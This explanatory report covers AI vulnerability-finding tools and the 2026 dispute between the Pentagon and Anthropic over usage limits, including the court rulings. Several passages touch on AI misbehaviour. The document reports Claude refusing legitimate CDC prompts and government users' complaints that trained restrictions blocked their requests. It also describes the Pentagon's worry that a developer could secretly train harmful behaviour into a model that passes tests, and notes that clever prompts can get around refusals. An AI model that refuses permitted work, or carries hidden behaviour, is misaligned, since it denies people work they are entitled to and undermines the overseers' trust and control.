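# Government use of frontier AI for national cyber defence, and the conflict with AI companies' safety policies

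## How frontier models find and fix software flaws, and why companies restrict them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. They write text and computer code, and can work on long tasks with little supervision. During 2026 the best of them became so good at finding software flaws that defence and intelligence agencies wanted to use them to protect their own networks. Their developers limit who may use them and for what, partly because a model that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers. This led to conflict in the United States, where the government punished Anthropic for its limits and used its model in the same year.

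### Vulnerabilities, exploits, zero-days and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Many serious ones involve memory. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program might set aside a block of memory for an image, fail to check the image's size, and write past the end of the block into memory that holds something else.

An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to make a system do what its owner did not intend. Many flaws only crash a program, and turning a crash into control of the machine takes skill. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a buffer overflow in libwebp, a widely used image compression library, that an attacker used in an iPhone exploit requiring no click from the victim.

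A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. It protects only those who install it, and many organisations take weeks or months to do so.

### From source code to patch

Testers have long looked for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input until something crashes. The method is crude, but every crash it produces is real. A frontier model instead reads the code, much as a human security researcher would. For this work, a company sets the model up as an agent that can open files, run commands, look at the output and decide what to do next.

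OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page and *FAQ* describe how the tool typically works. The agent copies the code into a container, an isolated environment that the system destroys when the job ends. It then writes a threat model, which summarizes where outsiders can reach the program, which parts trust which, and where sensitive data is stored. The customer can correct this summary. The agent uses it to examine the code and its change history and rank the places where something looks wrong.

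The agent then validates each suspected flaw by trying to trigger it inside the container, and the system keeps the commands, output and test results as evidence. Suspected flaws that the agent cannot reproduce stay on the list as unvalidated, with a log of what it tried. The report to the customer gives each flaw's location, root cause and severity, and includes a small patch where the agent can write one. A first scan of a large code base can take several days.

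A patch must fix the flaw without stopping the software from doing its job. CodeMender, the Google DeepMind agent that Popa and Flynn describe, compares the old and new versions of the program, runs tests on both, and uses a second model to check for unwanted changes in behaviour. When a check fails, the agent revises its patch. The cause of a flaw can be far from the symptom. In one of their examples, the crash report pointed to a buffer overflow, but the error was in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. In the project's first six months, to October 2025, open-source projects accepted 72 of its fixes, each of which a human researcher had reviewed before it was submitted.

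DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already tested the whole sequence in public. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025, and *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, ranks it as the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair flaws with no human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the final results. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real software, and the systems had 54 million lines of code to search. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, or 86% and 68% of the total, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year before. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost per task was about $152. The totals combine the work of seven systems, so each system may have found and patched far fewer flaws, but they showed that machines could do both.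 Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

### Where humans check the work

A person has to accept each patch before OpenAI's tool changes a customer's code. When OpenAI finds flaws in other people's software, a security engineer reviews each automated finding before the company reports it, under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*. Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source software for flaws on a large scale, and it pays six outside security firms to check the findings. The firms reproduce each flaw, judge how severe it is and write the report to the people who maintain the software.

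Review and patching lag behind discovery. Anthropic (2026) reported 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard as of 2 November 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, a rate of 94.2%. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

The 94.2% figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers will probably never fix. The firms had looked at only about a sixth of the candidates, so the figure cannot be applied to the rest. Google's *From finding to fixing* reports a high rate of false alarms from purely AI-driven scanners, and most of Anthropic's reports (3,225) went to maintainers without the firms' independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company also lowered several of its totals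 in November after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates. Even so, the models produce findings faster than people can confirm them, and people confirm them faster than maintainers fix them.

Disclosure deadlines add to the pressure on maintainers. Security researchers customarily report a flaw to the maintainer before publishing it, so that it can be patched before attackers learn of it. Anthropic has allowed 90 days. For reports from 1 January 2027 onward, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets targets of 30 days for the more severe flaws, 45 for the others, and seven for any flaw that attackers are already using. Short deadlines make sense if someone else with a similar model will soon find the same flaw, but they are harder on volunteer maintainers who already have many reports to handle. Anthropic commits to contacting a project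 and trying to agree on a pace before it sends large numbers of findings. It may also grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress and asks for them.

A patch can stop a crash and still break working programs. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) collected 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects and checked whether each machine-made patch stopped the known crash, passed the software's existing tests, and passed the test the developers had added when they fixed the bug. One bug was in the programming language PHP, whose range function makes a list of values between two endpoints but crashed when given a number and an empty list. One repair makes the function recognise mixed inputs correctly. Another rejects them, which stops the crash but breaks programs that legitimately give one endpoint as a number and the other as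 a number written as text. Both repairs pass every older test, and only the developers' new test distinguishes them.

Le and colleagues found that models often stop the crash but much less often pass the developers' test, and that newer models did only slightly better on the test. Scores also depended on the set-up. Telling the agent how to build and test the project raised its success at stopping crashes by about 20% in C and C++ code, and some agents with web access had looked up the published fix. The controlled experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.0, an old model by late 2026, so the pass rates are out of date. The gap between stopping a crash and fixing its cause will probably last longer. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports a similar gap across 178 C and C++ flaws, where expert reviewers saw differences between patches that automated tests had missed. Human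 developers also fairly often stop a crash without fixing its cause, but an agency that runs a weapons network or a payments system has good reason to want a person to review each patch before it is installed on a live machine.

### Why a company cannot tell attacker from defender

Attackers and defenders do the same work until they confirm a flaw. Suppose a user gives a model the code of an open-source file-transfer program and asks it to find a memory error and show that the error is real. The user may maintain the program, test security for a hospital that runs it, or belong to a ransomware gang. Having the code does not prove which, since anyone can download it, and neither does claiming to be an authorised tester.

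A request for an exploit does not show whether the user is an attacker or a defender. Google Cloud sells CodeMender partly on its ability to verify flaws with executable exploits, because an exploit is the best evidence that a flaw is real and should be fixed first. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their own systems. These testers differ from criminals in having the owner's permission, which the conversation alone cannot confirm. An AI company can usually learn more from an account's activity over time than from a single request, for instance when the account switches from source code to live systems on many unrelated networks.

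Once a flaw is confirmed, a defender writes a patch, while an attacker has to make the exploit reliable, join it to others and get it into the target. The attacker's steps worried Anthropic. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the company's restricted models with strong cyber abilities, could turn flaws into the building blocks of exploits and then combine the blocks into complete attacks. That was one of the main reasons Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations rather than releasing it generally.

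How much attackers have gained so far is harder to establish. A witness at a June hearing of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) knew of only one confirmed case of an attacker using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, and that attacker was a criminal. The true number may well be higher, because an exploit's code seldom reveals whether its author used AI. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by July researchers had determined that attackers had used AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions.

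There is also no agreement on whether attackers or defenders will gain more in the end. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examined nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, considered how AI would affect each, and concluded that the field has too many aspects for a single answer. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have since given a more definite timeline, which Galvin (2026) summarizes in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* as higher risk in the near term and better security in the long run if the investment is made.

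The National Academies accept that control over leading models may slow the spread of the strongest offensive abilities, but they doubt that it will be complete or last long, because developers in many countries publish models that anyone can download and run. On that view, restricting access gives defenders more time, which helps only if they use it to fix flaws. A restriction that also keeps the model from defenders wastes some of that time. Only one in eight reported flaws has been patched, so there is reason to worry that the time will be wasted.

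### Three kinds of limit, and what survives on a government network

A company can limit its model by technical safeguards, by a usage policy, and by its choice of customers.

Companies build in safeguards during training by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. They can also add filters, usually smaller models that check requests and answers and block or flag prohibited ones. *Section 3* (2026), a third-party summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's safety documentation for Mythos Preview, describes restricted access and monitoring by probes, which are small classifiers attached to the model. Safeguards act immediately on every request, but they judge content, so they don't solve the dual-use problem. A filter strict enough to stop criminals also blocks honest testers, and loosening it for the testers lets criminals through.

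A usage policy is a contractual rule on what the customer may do. It can forbid purposes that no filter could detect from the request alone, such as breaking into a system without its owner's consent. To enforce it, the company has to notice a breach and then suspend the account or go to court.

Under vetted access, a company judges the user rather than the request. It checks who users are and what they intend, and gives the more capable or less restricted model only to those who pass. Anthropic does this through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through Trusted Access for Cyber. Vetting is the most direct way to address questions of identity and permission, but also the slowest. It excludes defenders the company has not yet vetted, and it gives little protection if an attacker steals a vetted user's account.

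These limits work best when the model runs on the company's own computers, where the company can watch the traffic, update a filter overnight and close an account in minutes. Classified government networks have no connection to the public internet, so a model that serves them has to run inside them, on machines that the agency or a cleared cloud provider operates. Which limits the company can enforce there depends on who controls those machines and what the two sides have agreed.

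Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so they remain in place wherever the model is deployed. An ordinary user cannot switch them off, although a clever prompt may get around them, and anyone with the weights and the necessary skill can train them away. A filter protects the deployed model only if the company supplies it and the operator keeps it running. Its alerts go to the operator, and the company receives them only if the contract provides for that or it has cleared staff inside the operator's organisation.

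After delivery, the usage policy remains legally binding, but the company can no longer see how the agency uses the model. It must rely on what the agency tells it or on leaks, and if it suspects a breach, it faces a government that can cancel the contract and buy elsewhere. The company chooses its customer before delivery, but the agency then decides which of its staff use the model and on what targets. The company can refuse to supply the next version, which is a serious threat when models become outdated within months, but it may have no practical way to recall the one already installed.

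On a classified network, a company's restrictions on its model depend heavily on the wording of the contract. This helps explain why the Pentagon and Anthropic fought so hard over a few sentences in one.

### Who defends what in the United States

No single body protects American networks. The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. The NSA gathers signals intelligence, chiefly foreign communications, and protects national security systems, the networks that carry classified information or that military and intelligence operations depend on. It may therefore want a zero-day fixed because American systems contain it, or kept secret because foreign systems do, and the government has an interagency process for deciding which. A company that gives the NSA a model for defence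 has to take into account the agency's interest in keeping some flaws secret.

Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace, defends the Pentagon's networks day to day and attacks adversaries' networks when ordered to. Its commander also leads the NSA, under a long-standing arrangement. The Pentagon's chief information officer instead writes the department's rules for information technology and its security, and so has a large say in which products may run on its networks.

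The main cyber defence body outside the military is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. It helps protect civilian federal systems and critical infrastructure such as power and water. It can order civilian agencies to install a patch by a certain date, but it can generally only advise and help the private companies that own most of the infrastructure.

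Congress shapes the military side through the yearly defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2026 has a title on cyberspace, with a separate subtitle for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Agencies' access to the new models did not match their responsibilities. In April 2026 the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had Mythos Preview, but CISA, which protects civilian systems, did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

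### The GAO's assessment

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, published an assessment of the technology, *AI and Cybersecurity*, on 20 November 2026. GAO staff reviewed the literature, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. The report is more a careful collection of informed opinion than a set of new measurements.

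GAO found that AI has increased the reach, speed and precision of familiar kinds of attack, and gave two examples from 2026. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign, and got into devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no second login step, so ordinary precautions might well have stopped the campaign. In June, investigators described a more advanced setup, a laboratory in which several AI agents took attack techniques from published research, tried them against different security products and reported which malicious code escaped detection.

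GAO says models can make defenders' security tools and staff more efficient by searching source code for flaws, going through large amounts of network data quickly and scanning for newly known vulnerabilities. Models can bring new weaknesses into the systems they join, but many of the obstacles are not technical. They include cost, a shortage of people who understand both AI and security, poor data sharing, outdated rules and fragmented regulation. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence. This may be the most awkward finding for agencies choosing a product, because officials comparing models must rely on the makers' own tests and on benchmarks of the kind that Le and colleagues criticise.

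GAO offers 16 policy options but does not present them as recommendations. Several would write into policy the human checks that the companies already use. Agencies would validate the output of AI security tools before and during use, and would require a person to authorise any AI action with serious consequences. Another option would keep autonomous AI out of consequential functions until it has been certified. GAO also suggests that critical security functions have a fallback, either rule-based tools or manual procedures, in case an AI system fails or becomes unavailable. This could happen because of a technical fault or a dispute with the supplier.

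## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and Anthropic's refusal

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude more widely and asked Anthropic to drop every limit on that use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets with no human involved. By early March 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts on 27 August 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

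### How Claude reached the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers and delivers through its partners' platforms. Defence contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the government. In late February 2026 Anthropic was still the only company that had provided AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026).

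The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, cleared Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The California court found that the Pentagon did not identify any supply chain risk from Anthropic throughout this period.

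Claude Gov lacks the filters that can block harmful requests on the commercial model. It has only a monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores.

Anthropic also wrote a looser usage policy for the Pentagon, which by January 2026 allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Since Anthropic let the military use Claude to attack foreign networks, it was very unlikely to object to the military using it to defend American ones. The policy had banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare from the start, but these bans were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

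### The demand and the January memorandum

The negotiations began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to leading AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". It demanded the same of OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). From 4 December to 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering.

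An early dispute concerned a hypothetical missile attack. In December, according to Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic's side said the company had offered to allow missile defence. NBC News' *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense* (2026) supports this but cites only one unnamed person, who said Anthropic had agreed in December to both missile defence and cyber defence. A defence official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) a similar story about a nuclear missile but placed the conversation in January. The accounts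 might be compatible if Anthropic first suggested exceptions on request and later offered a standing one, but the public evidence does not show whether this happened.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the chance that a model will not behave as people intend. He also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The department's acquisition office had 180 days, until early July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

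The memorandum probably made it hard for Michael to compromise. An exception for Anthropic would have gone against his own secretary's written policy, and the other three companies could have asked for one too.

On 15 January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of his proposed limits. He wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations.

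### The ultimatum

While the emails stayed polite, both sides took the argument to the press. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". By mid-February a senior official was threatening to end the partnership, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

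The two sides had also clashed over a military operation overseas. Michael said in a court declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation during a conversation with a software supplier. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, thought the use was wrong or illegal, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use, and before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had no objection.

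Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not say Claude was unsafe or insecure. He added that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. One of them, xAI, had agreed the day before to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems for all lawful uses. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

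If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Analysts cited by Quartz noted that the two threats were contradictory, as did Amodei, because one would remove Claude from government and the other would force it to stay.

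The Pentagon's threats to apply the designation to Anthropic and to force it to keep supplying its software are easier to reconcile if the Pentagon was really worried about depending on the company. The more useful a tool is, the more harm it does to lose it when the supplier objects. But Congress wrote the designation for adversaries who might sabotage a system, and it would be strange to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying the software.

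The Pentagon then sent what it called its final offer. Anthropic objected that the offer contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will" (Axios, *Anthropic says Pentagon's "final offer" is unacceptable*, 2026). On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, posted that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Zeale quoted his post and reported that Michael made the same point about surveillance.

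If the Pentagon meant this, it planned to do little that Anthropic wanted to prevent. Fortune (2026) suggested that the dispute could depend on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". The contract would then matter mainly in doubtful cases, where it would determine whose definition applied. Amodei refused the offer the same day, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), and promised to help the military move to another supplier if the Pentagon wanted one.

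### The directives and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and similar users had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that period.

Hegseth posted his own directive a little over an hour later. He ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred those companies from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

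Civilian agencies started cutting off Claude that day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the platform it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude for its staff. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, ordered firewalls to block all its users from Anthropic's tools. The agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

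Michael completed the written justification, a four-page memorandum on the risk, on Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In his view, a manageable negotiation had become a national security threat because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", used the talks for publicity and questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

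The "approval role" seems to refer to the telephone call in the missile argument. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the limits. The California court found no evidence that the company had asked for any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. The letter was narrower than his post and excluded the company from supplying national security systems, directly or through another contractor. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered Claude only when they used it as a direct part of a Pentagon contract.

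On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." But on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and applied the ban to contractors' work for the department.

No deal followed, and Anthropic sued on 9 March. Judge Lin ruled the measures unlawful in August, but in September the D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion under a different statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

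### The case for "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's argument starts with who should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress passes the laws that bind them. A limit in a supplier's contract adds a rule that no voter approved and officials cannot change without the company's consent. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that control of military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Amodei had largely accepted this in his February statement, which said that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions.

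The practical argument is that commanders depend on their tools and must keep a substitute ready for any that might not work when needed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates this uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses of a critical system. On that view, even a sincere supplier that intends no harm could hesitate when the military most needs the system.

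Vague limits add to the uncertainty. The senior official who spoke to Axios in February said there was a considerable grey area around both bans, and the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. If a person launches a drone at an area and software picks the target in the last few seconds, lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a human was involved. An officer in the middle of an operation needs an answer at once, and under "any lawful use" can get one from the military's own lawyers.

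The D.C. Circuit found this worry well supported. The judges noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. They also thought the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

All this gives the Pentagon a strong reason to buy from another supplier. Amodei agreed that it was free to do so and repeatedly offered to help with the transition. The argument supports the wider measures much less, since the Pentagon's need for dependable weapons is irrelevant to whether the federal housing finance regulator may use Claude.

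### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic's main argument on autonomous weapons was about reliability. Language models make mistakes that their makers cannot fully predict, and the danger grows when a model acts for long periods with little supervision. An analyst who reads an intelligence summary may catch a wrong answer in it, but if a weapon has no human in the loop, nobody can catch the error before it fires.

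Amodei wrote in his February statement that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but it had not accepted.

The military tests its own weapons and can judge when one is ready, so Anthropic could arguably have supplied the model with a warning. The company answered that it knew its models' failure modes better than any customer did, and would not knowingly supply a product that put soldiers and civilians at risk. That is reasonable, but it would no longer justify the limit if the models became dependable enough.

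In the surveillance argument, by contrast, better models make the problem worse. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record shows little by itself, and an analyst would need a long time to assemble a picture of one person's life from them. Doing this for millions of people used to be impractical, but a model can do it automatically. Amodei argued that the purchases are legal only because the law has not caught up with what AI can do with the records.

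This answers the Pentagon's assurance that mass surveillance is already illegal. Some forms are, but those that worried Amodei might well be lawful, in which case an "any lawful use" clause would permit them. Critics can fairly object that closing gaps in privacy law is Congress's job, and that a company's contract is a poor substitute because it covers only that company's product. But Congress had not closed the gap, and until it did, accepting the clause would have meant agreeing in advance to whatever the law failed to forbid.

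Anthropic's position was also partly moral. It told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The Pentagon was therefore right that Anthropic was making a judgement about how a democracy should use force and watch its citizens, as well as giving an engineer's warning about a product.

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael's most serious charge, which he made to the court on 17 March, was that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation.

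In sworn statements, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector answered that the company's role ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and that it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down after that. The deployed model is static, so it does not drift or degrade by itself. Anthropic cannot send it updates the way a phone maker does. It has to train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the cloud providers and the Pentagon have tested it and the Pentagon has approved it.

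Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this, but the government produced nothing to contradict it. The Pentagon runs the systems and was auditing them for malicious changes, so it was well placed to find any hidden connection. Michael's next declaration, on 24 March, no longer mentioned a shut-off. Government lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the department's true concern.

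They argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version by secretly training harmful behaviour into it before delivery. This is harder to rule out. The Pentagon tests each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compares the answers with those of earlier models and humans. These tests cover the situations that testers think of, so a model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances might pass. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of release could leave less time for testing.

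However, every supplier poses the same risk, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The California court found that Anthropic differed only in having lost the government's trust, for which the government cited the company's questions and public criticism. The government did not point to any attempt or plan by Anthropic to interfere with a military operation.

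The Pentagon's worry is partly justified, because Claude keeps its trained refusals after delivery. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. A refusal in combat would be far more serious, but the Pentagon can check for this defect before it approves a model, and any model with trained refusals may have it.

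In the missile scenario, an officer who used Claude against incoming missiles without calling Anthropic would have broken a contract, but the company had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and could not have stopped the model from running. Any complaint or lawsuit would have come long after the missiles had landed or been shot down.

The two bans were thus much weaker than the Pentagon's word "veto" implies. Both sides still fought hard over them, probably because of the precedent. By signing "any lawful use", Anthropic would have given up its only protection against the two uses once the model was on a classified network. If the Pentagon had accepted the bans, it would have acknowledged that a supplier may limit lawful military action, at a time when it was negotiating with three other suppliers.

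### What happened to cyber defence

The two sides agreed about cyber defence throughout. Anthropic's usage policy had allowed even offensive cyber operations before the dispute, and Amodei listed cyber operations among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude in the statement refusing its terms. Neither of Anthropic's two bans concerned finding software flaws or protecting networks. None of the seven flagship projects in Hegseth's January memorandum was about defending networks, either.

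The punishment applied regardless of how agencies used Claude. Trump's order covered all of Anthropic's technology, and the 180-day removal order covered every Pentagon network. The firewall blocks at Homeland Security cut off everyone there, including CISA's defenders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in late March that some federal leaders privately still wanted Anthropic's AI for both warfighting and cyber defence. A person familiar with Hegseth's thinking told the outlet that there was nothing to discuss unless the company accepted any lawful use.

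## Two courts on whether Anthropic is a supply chain risk

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two statutes, and Congress assigned disputes under them to different courts. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code applies only to the military, and a supplier can challenge its use in an ordinary federal trial court. Anthropic did that in San Francisco, where it also sued over Trump's order and Hegseth's post. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the head of any federal agency exclude a supplier. Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review these exclusions, and the supplier must request review within 60 days of the notice, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March 2026.

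### "An adversary" and "any person"

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the possibility that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service got into the Pentagon's classified networks with malware on a USB drive. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

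The definition in section 4713 is similar, but it covers the conduct of "any person". It also adds data theft to the list of acts and ends the list with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert".

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest act | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, and the data on it |
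| Who can use it | The secretary of war | The head of any agency |
| Notice to the supplier | No duty in the statute | Before the decision, or afterwards if national security is urgently at stake |
| Less intrusive measures | Written finding that none is reasonably available, with an explanation to Congress | Written finding that none is reasonably available |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
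| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August | Lost 2-1, 25 September |

Section 4713 applies to a "person", which certainly includes an American company with a Top Secret clearance, even though such a company is hard to call an adversary. The difficult question is whether the person must intend harm. The words "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest so, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the earlier items. But "manipulate" can also mean "control", and a company that trains its model to refuse some tasks controls what the product will do.

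### The March injunction and the April refusal

The two courts first disagreed over what should happen while the cases continued. On 26 March Judge Lin barred the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's post or the section 3252 designation. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

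On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. Anthropic had presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They gave more weight to the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. But they agreed to hear the case quickly, and heard arguments on 19 May.

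From April, therefore, civilian agencies were free to use Claude again, while the Pentagon could still exclude it.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave her final decision on 27 August in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She decided the case without a trial because the two sides agreed on the important facts.

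Her main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, in violation of the First Amendment. Much of the evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth had accused the company in a post of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum included the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government did not dispute that measures this severe would discourage an ordinary company from speaking out. In a supporting brief, 38 employees of leading AI companies said the measures would also discourage professional debate about AI's dangers.

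The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Judge Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years and recorded no supply chain concern until the dispute reached the press. Second, the government had told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

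American courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer. Judge Lin held that this leeway did not apply because Hegseth had told private companies to end even unrelated business with Anthropic. She also held that the government would have lost even if the leeway had applied. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

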